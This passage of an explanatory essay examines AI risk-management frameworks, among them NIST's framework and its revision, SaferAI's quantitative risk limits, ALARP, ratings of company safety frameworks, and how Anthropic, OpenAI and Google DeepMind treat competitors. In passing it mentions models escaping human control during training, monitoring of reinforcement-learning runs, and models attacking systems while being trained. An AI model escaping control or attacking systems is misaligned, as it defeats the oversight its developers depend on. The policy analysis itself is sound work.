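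Measure offers much less help with them. Its longest category, MEASURE 2, includes reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. It has no separate measure for the combined effect of many deployments, and no threshold at which that effect becomes serious. Where suitable measurements do not exist, the company should consider ways of tracking the risk (MEASURE 3.2), and it should document anything it will not or cannot measure (MEASURE 1.1). So the team could correctly identify the loss of jobs, document that it cannot measure the loss, and proceed with the release.

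There is a reasonable excuse for this gap. NIST notes that experts do not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that people can game a simple metric or rely on it too much. A poor measure of systemic harm might be worse than none. But a missing measurement should not count in favour of release, because NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not make it either low or high.

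The people who could measure the harm also work for different organisations. The developer knows how many shops run its agent, while each shop sees what happens to its own customers. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in online safety. Terrorist groups use several platforms at once, so each company sees only part of what they do, and companies have had to share information to deal with them. The paper recommends the same kind of cooperation between AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems.

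They also recommend judging severity by the criteria in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the NIST framework does not mention: how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and whether anyone can put it right. Leaks from the second version of the refund agent would affect about 400 people. Most of them would suffer a nuisance, but for someone hiding from a violent former partner, a leaked address could be extremely dangerous, and nobody can make it secret again. These criteria don't set a point at which a company should stop, but they measure the harm to the victims rather than the loss to the company, which would be an improvement on a bare tolerance of 100 or 500 leaks.

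NIST does some of the measuring for frontier models itself, through CAISI, but separately from the framework. CAISI coordinates tests for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and NIST says CAISI has agreements with frontier developers that give it privileged access to models before and after deployment. A developer could use the results in its own Measure stage, but would still have to decide what level of risk to accept.

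### The revision

NIST is now revising the framework. It reports that the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes have little to do with risk tolerance.

This will predictably affect GOVERN 3, which deals with workforce diversity, equity and inclusion by name, and MAP 1.2, which calls for "demographic diversity" among the people who establish a system's context. MEASURE 2.12, which covers environmental impact, is less certain to be affected because it does not mention the climate. None of the provisions on business value, costs or risk tolerance depends on the deleted topics. Still, misinformation and climate change both do harm far beyond a product's users, and developers who work from the revised text will have fewer reminders to look for such harms.

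In March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework among its upcoming work. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that on 7 April the agency released a concept note, an early outline, for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is for operators of essential systems such as energy, healthcare and transport. Failures in these sectors spread easily, so the profile would be a good place for guidance on systemic harm.

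On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now use to mean AI in general, so the title does not limit the framework to frontier models. The diagram accompanying the announcement still has the four functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

The version number suggests a larger change than deleting three topics, because under the numbering scheme NIST adopted in 2023, the first digit changes only with a major revision. Version 1.0 remains the latest finished text while the agency collects comments. For frontier developers, the most important question is whether the final version will still let each organisation set its own tolerance for catastrophic risk. New measures for harm across many deployments would matter nearly as much.

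### A certificate and a risk register

NIST does not certify companies, so a developer that says it follows the framework is asking customers to take its word for it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems (the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work), partly fills this gap. An outside auditor can check an organisation's system and issue a certificate. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online reference page, calls the standard the "certifiable complement" to NIST's framework.

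The two can share much of their paperwork. The refund agent's list of roles and responsibilities from GOVERN 2.1 and its monitoring plans from MANAGE 4.1 would also be useful to an auditor. Nemko Digital writes that organisations increasingly align the two, though as part of a certification business it has a commercial interest in the trend. A certificate is evidence that a company has a working management system, but it does not establish that a particular model is safe or replace the company's own risk criteria with a limit set by the public.

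The other companion comes from NIST itself and is more directly about money. Large companies usually keep risk registers, which list each risk's likelihood, possible impact and the person responsible for it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-221, explains how registers for technology risks can feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists super intelligence among the technologies covered. NIST wants organisations to express the risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can compare them with other business risks. The comment period ended on 7 December 2026.

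If the security team reports a "prompt-injection success rate of 0.02%" and the sales team reports a possible loss of $2 million, executives will probably give more attention to the sales team. The security team is more likely to get money to fix its risk if it can describe that risk in terms of lost contracts and bad publicity.

Translating harm into financial terms can also leave most of it out. For the earlier choice between immediate release and three more months of testing, the register would compare the $200 million cost of waiting with the $30 million that waiting would save the company. It would omit the other $270 million of expected harm that waiting prevents.

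The word "mission" offers a way around this if the company's mission includes public safety. But the people who define the mission also answer for the company's profits, and Witte presents technology risk in the context of an enterprise's "broader mission and business objectives". Reputation helps only when the public is likely to find out who caused an accident.

### Does following the framework reduce harm?

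Nobody appears to have published a comparison showing that companies suffer or cause fewer AI accidents after adopting the NIST framework. Such a study would be difficult because a company can call itself a user of the framework whether it applies all 72 subcategories or only ten. Careful companies are also more likely to adopt it, so a lower accident rate among them would be weak evidence that the framework works. And a company that starts looking for incidents properly will at first report more of them. NIST planned to review the framework's content and usefulness, with formal input from the AI community by 2028.

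Without such a comparison, the case for the framework rests on how it should work. In the refund example, the tests revealed 2,000 leaks that the developer might otherwise have missed, and a cheap filter removed most of them. A company has good reason to make such an improvement once it knows about the problem. The framework is less likely to change the company's decision about the remaining 400 leaks, because reducing them to 50 would cost $2 million in sales.

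NIST's defenders can point out that it developed the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Companies are more likely to use a method they helped to write. But involving so many organisations also makes it hard to agree on a strict limit, because any limit low enough to matter would probably block some company's product.

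A flexible text also lasts longer. Allison-Hope and colleagues note that the EU began drafting its AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, before generative AI became prominent, so both laws may not deal well with its effects. They suggest that law should mostly set general direction and require processes such as risk assessment, while voluntary industry standards handle particular technical problems, because standards are easier to update. This conclusion suits large AI companies, and four of the five authors worked at Google. The authors base it on long practical experience rather than measured outcomes. But their point about flexibility is sound, since a rule written for chatbots in 2022 could easily have missed agents that issue refunds.

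Flexibility also lets companies keep their safety work in proportion. A small shop that installs the refund agent does not need the same safety programme as the company that trained the underlying model. A single fixed standard for all AI would be either too demanding for the shop or too weak for the frontier developer. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can waste scarce resources and draw attention away from the worst dangers.

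That is a good argument for having different limits for different systems, but a weaker one for letting each company choose its own. Allison-Hope and colleagues accept that the law may rightly ban some uses, and they recommend a mix of general processes and detailed requirements. Under that mix, the shop and its supplier could decide how many mistaken refusals to tolerate, and someone outside the company could set the limit on catastrophic risk from the underlying model.

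## How would a risk limit work if it were set before the business case?

Under the NIST framework, the refund agent's developer could set its risk limit after estimating sales. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose setting the limit first. They wrote it for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and took much of the method from aviation and nuclear power.

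### From a limit to a pair of indicators

The developer first states a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and an amount of damage per year. If the damage is hard to quantify, it can describe a scenario and state only its probability. For example, it might accept at most a 10% yearly chance that someone uses its model to help damage critical infrastructure.

Nobody can measure that chance directly, so the developer translates it into two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, for instance by its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. A model that reaches a given danger level may go ahead only if its safeguards reach the matching level. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark,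 needs "security level 3" against theft. This requirement is supposed to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

A risk model, like the one for ransomware described earlier, links a test score to a probability of damage. Experts estimate the steps for which there is no data. They might estimate, for example, which hacking task an AI model would have to master before a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. That task then goes into the benchmark, so passing it indicates an estimated increase in real-world risk.

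If the safeguards fall short, the developer has to pause development until they improve. Withholding the product from customers is not enough, because Campos and colleagues think a model could escape human control during training. They also want most of this work done before the final training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a team that starts early is under less pressure to weaken its standards to meet a release date.

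### Forty attacks a year

In a hypothetical example, criminals use a developer's model in forty attempted attacks on power companies each year. Without safeguards, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, which gives an average of two incidents a year. The limit is 0.1 incidents a year, or one every ten years. The safeguards must therefore stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. In general:

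required share stopped = 1 − limit / (attempts × chance of success)

A careful developer also leaves a safety margin between the estimated risk and the limit, to allow for error in the estimate. If it aims for half the limit, 0.05, the safeguards must stop 97.5% of attempts instead of 95%, so only half as many can get through. The number of attempts could then double to eighty before the developer exceeded the real limit.

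Any two of the limit, the model's abilities and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. Suppose a better model raises the attackers' chance of success to 10%. The developer now needs to stop 97.5% of attackers to meet the original limit, and 98.75% with the margin. If its best safeguards stop only 90%, it has to hold back the model's abilities so that they give attackers no more than a 2.5% chance, even without a margin. Campos and colleagues expect developers to be in this position often, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks.

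The developer also has to show that its safeguards stop at least 97.5% of attacks. To be 95% confident of this, it would need to run 119 independent test attacks and have the safeguards stop every one. Even that assumes that real attackers are no more inventive than the testers.

### When strong safeguards drive customers away

Stronger filters usually refuse more honest requests as well. Suppose the developer in the example can choose among three settings:

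| Attacks stopped | Incidents a year | Honest requests refused | Yearly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 1% | $500 million |
| 95% | 0.1 | 2% | $480 million |
| 97.5% | 0.05 | 6% | $400 million |

Only the last setting meets the limit with its margin, so the developer gives up $100 million a year. Campos and colleagues do not discuss customers who leave because of strict safeguards, but under their rule lost sales do not justify relaxing the limit. The developer could keep some of the business by checking customers' identities and giving full access only to those it has vetted.

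The company could also pay for a better filter. A filter that stopped 97.5% of attacks while refusing only 2% of honest requests would be worth $80 million a year to the company. Without the limit, the company would choose the 90% setting, and the better filter would earn it nothing. A firm limit therefore gives a developer a commercial reason to do safety research.

The limit works less well if the customers move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, because the criminals can move too. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so one company's limit can only be a share of it. If ten developers each kept to 0.1 incidents a year, the total would still be one a year. Somebody has to divide the acceptable risk among them, and no single developer can do that.

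Business value also enters this approach in two places. Campos and colleagues let a developer divide its risk tolerance among different abilities, based on their expected benefits and its own strategic priorities. A company that mostly sells coding tools could allocate most of its tolerance to the risk of cyberattacks, without raising the total. More worryingly, they would also let a developer depart significantly from other industries' norms if it documented its reasons, for instance in a detailed cost-benefit analysis. A developer that wrote this analysis after seeing its sales forecast would have the same problem the refund agent's managers started with.

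### Letting cost count

Many safety engineers use a more flexible rule that requires a company to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the rule separates risks that nothing can justify from risks low enough to accept without further work. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk as long as this is reasonably practicable, which depends partly on cost.

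Suppose each attack on a power company does $300 million of damage. Going from the 90% setting to the 95% setting prevents $30 million of expected damage a year and costs $20 million in sales, so the developer should do it. Going to 97.5% prevents another $15 million but costs $80 million. ALARP gives the developer a good case for stopping at 95%, but the fixed limit with its margin requires it to continue.

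ALARP can also be stricter than a fixed limit. If an extra $1 million a year would raise the share of attacks stopped from 97.5% to 99%, it would prevent $9 million of damage. A fixed limit wouldn't require a developer that already meets it to spend the money, but ALARP would, unless the remaining risk is already low enough to accept.

As in the earlier examples, the result depends on whose losses the developer counts. A developer that pays for a tenth of the damage saves only $3 million from the first improvement, so an outside regulator would have to make it count everyone's losses. The regulator would also have to check the sales forecast, which the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

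Fixed limits and ALARP can work together, as they do in the British nuclear industry. Ziosi and colleagues cite the nuclear regulator's figures, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. ALARP applies between the two. This combination would suit frontier AI better than either rule alone. The upper limit would hold whatever the sales forecast, and developers would still have to make cheap safety improvements below it.

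### Who sets the number, and from what data?

Regulators set these numbers in aviation and nuclear power. Campos and colleagues think they should also be set for AI through a democratically legitimate process. Until that happens, they want developers to consult the public, set a tolerance themselves and document it. As in the NIST framework, the weakness is that developers choose their own tolerance. But if a company publishes its number, outsiders can at least see when the company exceeds or quietly raises it. At present they have to guess a developer's tolerance from the safeguards it uses.

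Regulators in the older industries also have much better data. The American limit for aircraft is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. At that rate, ten thousand aircraft flying continuously would have one such failure roughly every eleven years. Checking the limit by counting crashes would therefore take decades, even in aviation.

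Engineers calculate the risk of a rare accident from smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. In a fault tree, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In an event tree, they start with one fault and follow what could happen next. If a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, both will fail about once in every million times they are needed, provided the failures are independent.

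Developers cannot multiply the failure rates of two AI filters in this way, because a trick that defeats the first filter may also defeat the second. An attacker who finds such a trick can then pass it on to others. The forty attacks in the example might all fail for years and then all succeed in the same week, after somebody publishes a trick that works on both filters.

*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, adds that nuclear technology changes slowly, while a new AI model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete within months. It recommends borrowing from fields that share particular features with AI: cybersecurity for dealing with adversaries, finance for fast-moving risks, and environmental protection for harm that falls on society. These fields offer useful techniques but no ready-made limit for AI.

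A developer can't wait for accidents to provide the missing evidence either. Suppose the true rate in the example is 0.2 incidents a year, twice the limit. There is still a 37% chance that five years will pass without an incident, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

### Three unsolved problems

Ziosi and colleagues list several reasons why developers would struggle to show that they had met a limit. Two of Ziosi's co-authors, Papadatos and Murray, also worked on the SaferAI framework, so the criticism comes partly from people who favour numerical limits.

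One difficulty is adding up different kinds of risk. A single model might help criminals steal money, help a terrorist make a pathogen, discriminate against job applicants and gradually weaken public trust. A developer could weight these harms and add them up, but somebody would have to decide how many unfair job rejections are as bad as one death. A simple sum also leaves out how the harms can make each other worse.

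Some industries let a company accept a higher risk in one place if it reduces risk by at least as much elsewhere. Under this rule, an AI developer could offset a greater danger from pathogens by protecting privacy better. The alternative is to reject a model if any one of its risks is unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues leave open which rule is right, and most developers' frameworks do not address the question.

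Rare events have little or no historical data, so developers can ask experts, but nobody has properly established how far to trust expert estimates about frontier AI. In the worked example, if one expert puts the attackers' chance of success at 1% and another puts it at 10%, the safeguards need to stop 75% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed by the first estimate and 97.5% by the second. Researchers have made some progress with cyberattacks. They have built nine risk models that break an attack into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, and use test results to estimate the difference AI makes.

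A calculated risk can also look more certain than it is. "97.5%" sounds like a measurement, but it may rest on one person's guess about criminals. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide this uncertainty, particularly when managers use it to compare different kinds of risk or divide a budget. Multiplying probability by severity, as Campos and colleagues prefer in the long run, also hides the size of the possible loss. A 1% chance of $500 million in damage and a 0.001% chance of $500 billion both come to $5 million, but a country could recover from the first loss far more easily than from the second.

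These problems are a stronger argument against a precise limit than against any limit. A developer could give a range instead of a single figure and require the model to pass at the pessimistic end. In the example, the model would need to stop 97.5% of attacks even if most experts thought 90% was enough. This would be expensive, which would give the developer a reason to pay for better estimates.

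### How far the companies' frameworks fall short

SaferAI has compared this method with what companies publish. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* reported early ratings in July 2025. The full evaluation followed in December and covers twelve frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which companies state the dangers they test for and the safeguards those dangers trigger.

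The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if it did not mention a practice to 100% if it met the highest standard. They gave less credit for "may" than for "will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency. The criteria have different weights and fall into four areas, each of which counts for a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The second area includes the risk tolerance, the paired indicators and the commitment to pause. A revised text from 2026 gives these results:

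| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

No company states its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm would be acceptable. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse either, like the 97.5% in the example. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI share the highest score on pausing development when safeguards fall short, which is 50%.

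Other gaps have less to do with numbers. Nine of the twelve companies score zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three score at most 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%. None of the companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting provisions their competitors have already written. In risk analysis and evaluation, however, copying the best provisions would yield only 39%, perhaps because some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

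The scores measure how closely each company matches SaferAI's own proposal. The researchers derived all 65 criteria from Campos and colleagues' framework, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about SaferAI's first rating system, describes the same approach. The evaluation discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third. A company with a low score for risk tolerance could reasonably answer that any number it gave would be a guess. But all twelve companies also scored zero for protecting outside evaluators' findings, and that answer doesn't excuse this score, because a company can promise to protect those findings without any new science.

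The researchers also graded documents rather than conduct. A company can score well on promises it later breaks, or badly if it works carefully but doesn't publish the details. The middle of the ranking depends on this choice. AI Lab Watch, which rates more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

Some of the documents are now out of date. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI does not appear to have published newer scores, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers some of the same topics, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It finds that five leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published fuller frameworks. These still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

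According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), none of the nine companies in the index earned better than a C+. Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, as in SaferAI's ranking. The index's grades are not directly comparable with SaferAI's, because the index also covers documented harms and technical risks. But the institute behind the index also found numerical thresholds missing, so that gap probably does not result only from SaferAI's choice of criteria.

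## What do developers' own frameworks say when a competitor moves first?

Frontier safety frameworks give developers a procedure for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, though they rarely contain numerical limits. OpenAI went through its procedure in 2026 with Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds for the company's models, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

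Astra did so well in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, so it tightened security. After further tests, the company announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that the model had met the threshold. An internal group of leaders then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's top management can accept or reject.

Every step concerns the developer's own model. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, customers and criminals can both move to the competitor, as with a fixed risk limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each address this situation differently in their frameworks.

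### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to delay training or deploying such a model until the safeguards were ready.

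Anthropic's promise to wait already had an exception. Under a footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its framework, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, reversed this. Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by the difficulty of knowing when a model has crossed a threshold. Quick biology tests could neither rule out nor confirm a serious risk, and more powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly, so Anthropic could not count on a law to bind its competitors.

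Its other difficulty was that some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, an American research organisation, had described its highest standard of protection against theft, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

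It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. Three of its thresholds show how far apart the two can be:

| A model's ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or improve them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
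| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses, and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes | Make a similar argument that also covers well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Automating AI research | Carry out ambitious security projects, record all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed teams, nor malicious insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

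Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for the known weapons, but it offers no such assurance for automated AI research. It describes its planned work on that risk in detail, yet the company could finish all of it and still be unable to make the argument in the last column. Under the old policy, the company would normally have had to wait if it had a gap like this.

Anthropic justifies the change with a collective action argument. The total risk depends on every developer, so one company may reduce it very little by stopping. If the others continue with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

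### The three commitments about competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise to wait. It has three commitments, each with its own trigger.

**"Anthropic in the lead"** applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it can do so, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

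**"Competitors have strong safety measures."** This case applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon develop one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then at least match their overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and will delay its own highly capable models until it does.

Under **"general upleveling,"** Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up if a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything. This is the only commitment that does not require a highly capable model.

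The bar for "highly capable" is high. A model meets it if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which can happen in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further.

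Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better methods each year, or 9 in total. At double speed, they would gain a factor of about 81 (9 × 9) in one year. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet this test, even if progress would be far slower without AI. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research for years without triggering the stronger commitments by this route.

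Once Anthropic has a highly capable model, its promises come to this:

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Does it promise to delay if its safeguards fall short? |
|---|---|
| None is close | Yes, while it keeps a significant lead |
| All the close ones have strong safeguards | Yes, until it matches them |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No |
| It cannot tell how close or how careful they are | No firm promise; it uses its best judgement |

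The gap is in the third row, which covers the race that worried Armstrong and colleagues, where a team with a close rival has the most reason to cut its precautions. One careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, even if four others are careful. Anthropic could still stop in that case, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but it has not promised to.

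The commitment that applies when Anthropic leads can also expire too early. For example, the company might be nine months ahead but need twelve months to make its model safe. After perhaps six months, it might decide that its remaining lead is no longer significant and proceed with only half of the safety work done.

Anthropic judges whether each trigger applies, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. Its promises to delay require "clear" or "strong" evidence, so doubt about competitors tends to leave it free to proceed. At least one outside reviewer must examine Anthropic's regular Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewer can publish disagreements but cannot order a delay. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures,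 not whether its decisions were right.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already tried to check something close to the trigger. Anthropic gave METR's researchers extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, but it means that, because of competition, the public can't see much of the evidence on whether the commitments about competitors apply.

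The frameworks' provisions about competitors may already matter in practice. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary, the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part is the threshold for automated AI research, the promises to delay now depend only on what Anthropic believes about its competitors.

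Anthropic's policy sets conditions on using competitors as a reason to go ahead. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk and proceeds partly because its own marginal risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, how much this influenced the decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's chief executive cannot approve the Risk Report without the board and an oversight trust. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

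### Did Anthropic drop the promise because it was becoming costly?

The obvious objection is that a promise to wait is useful only when waiting would hurt the developer's business. By its own account, Anthropic kept the promise for its 2025 models, when it could introduce the safeguards at reasonable cost, but feared it might not be able to do the same for later models and rewrote the policy before it reached them. Outsiders who had relied on the 2023 text would have lost its protection at about the time they were likely to need it.

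Anthropic's point about impossible safeguards is a weaker defence than it looks. The company had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so it could have kept its word by not training the models, though that would have been very costly. The change therefore has to rest on the collective action argument that the world would have been worse off if Anthropic alone had kept the promise.

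GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, cautiously sides with Anthropic in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It welcomes the Risk Reports and the published safety goals, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and concludes that the effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other developers respond.

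GovAI's preference for honesty is reasonable if Anthropic would have broken its old promise anyway, but nobody knows whether it would have. A firm promise gives employees and critics something to hold the company to when it is under pressure, and makes it easy to see if the company breaks it. The new safety goals are weaker in this respect because Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments", though it says it will try not to lower them just because it cannot meet them.

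### When OpenAI and Google DeepMind may adjust

OpenAI added its own clause about competitors in April 2025. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger, on four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the situation has really arisen.
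- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In a hypothetical example, OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of cyberattacks, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 60% and still be more protective than the competitor. If attackers can all use the competitor's model easily, weakening OpenAI's safeguards may add little to the overall risk. If that model is expensive or available only to selected customers, many attackers would switch to OpenAI's. OpenAI makes this judgement itself, and it would stand to gain from concluding that weaker safeguards add little risk.

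If every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. The requirement to add no meaningful risk would slow this decline, but each small reduction would look harmless next to the damage the worst model was already doing.

On paper, OpenAI's default position is now stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI requires its safeguards unless a competitor behaves badly and OpenAI decides to adjust them, while Anthropic promises to wait for adequate safeguards only in certain competitive situations. The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI's management decides what counts as enough risk reduction.

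Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The February 2025 version recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they do much less good if only one developer adopts them. For example, if three companies have equally dangerous models and only one protects its model well against theft, a thief will go to one of the others. Google DeepMind therefore wrote that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is the vaguest of the three positions, because Google DeepMind set no conditions comparable to OpenAI's, which at least require OpenAI to announce an adjustment and stay ahead of the competitor that caused it.

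### OpenAI's revision in 2026

OpenAI has since begun to extend its framework. In May, its separate document on its legal obligations described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August the company had concluded that it needed something broader.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It explained why in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after early results for Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had drawn attention to dangers that arise before a model reaches any customer.

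OpenAI's main change is to apply safeguards earlier and to more models. It had concentrated its monitoring on the uses and training runs it considered most dangerous. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. It plans to combine monitoring, security and work on the models' behaviour in a revised Preparedness Framework.

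In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still writing a framework to turn this proposal into rules. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges the safeguards by stage. Researchers first contain models in isolated environments. The company then tests the models' behaviour and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when customers get access. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

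OpenAI's August explanation sets no conditions on what competitors must do. The company accepted delays and a large computing bill without first asking anyone else to do the same. This is some evidence that a developer can tighten its safeguards alone, at least for a while and after a serious scare. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to act, since a model that attacks other systems during training can badly damage its own developer.

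### Does stopping alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's collective action argument can be tested with simple arithmetic. In a hypothetical example, a developer's models create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and its competitor's create a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. If the developer stops, its 1% disappears. The world becomes less safe only if the competitor's risk then rises above 4%, which is an increase of a third. In general, stopping makes things worse only when

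increase in competitors' risk > risk from the developer's own models

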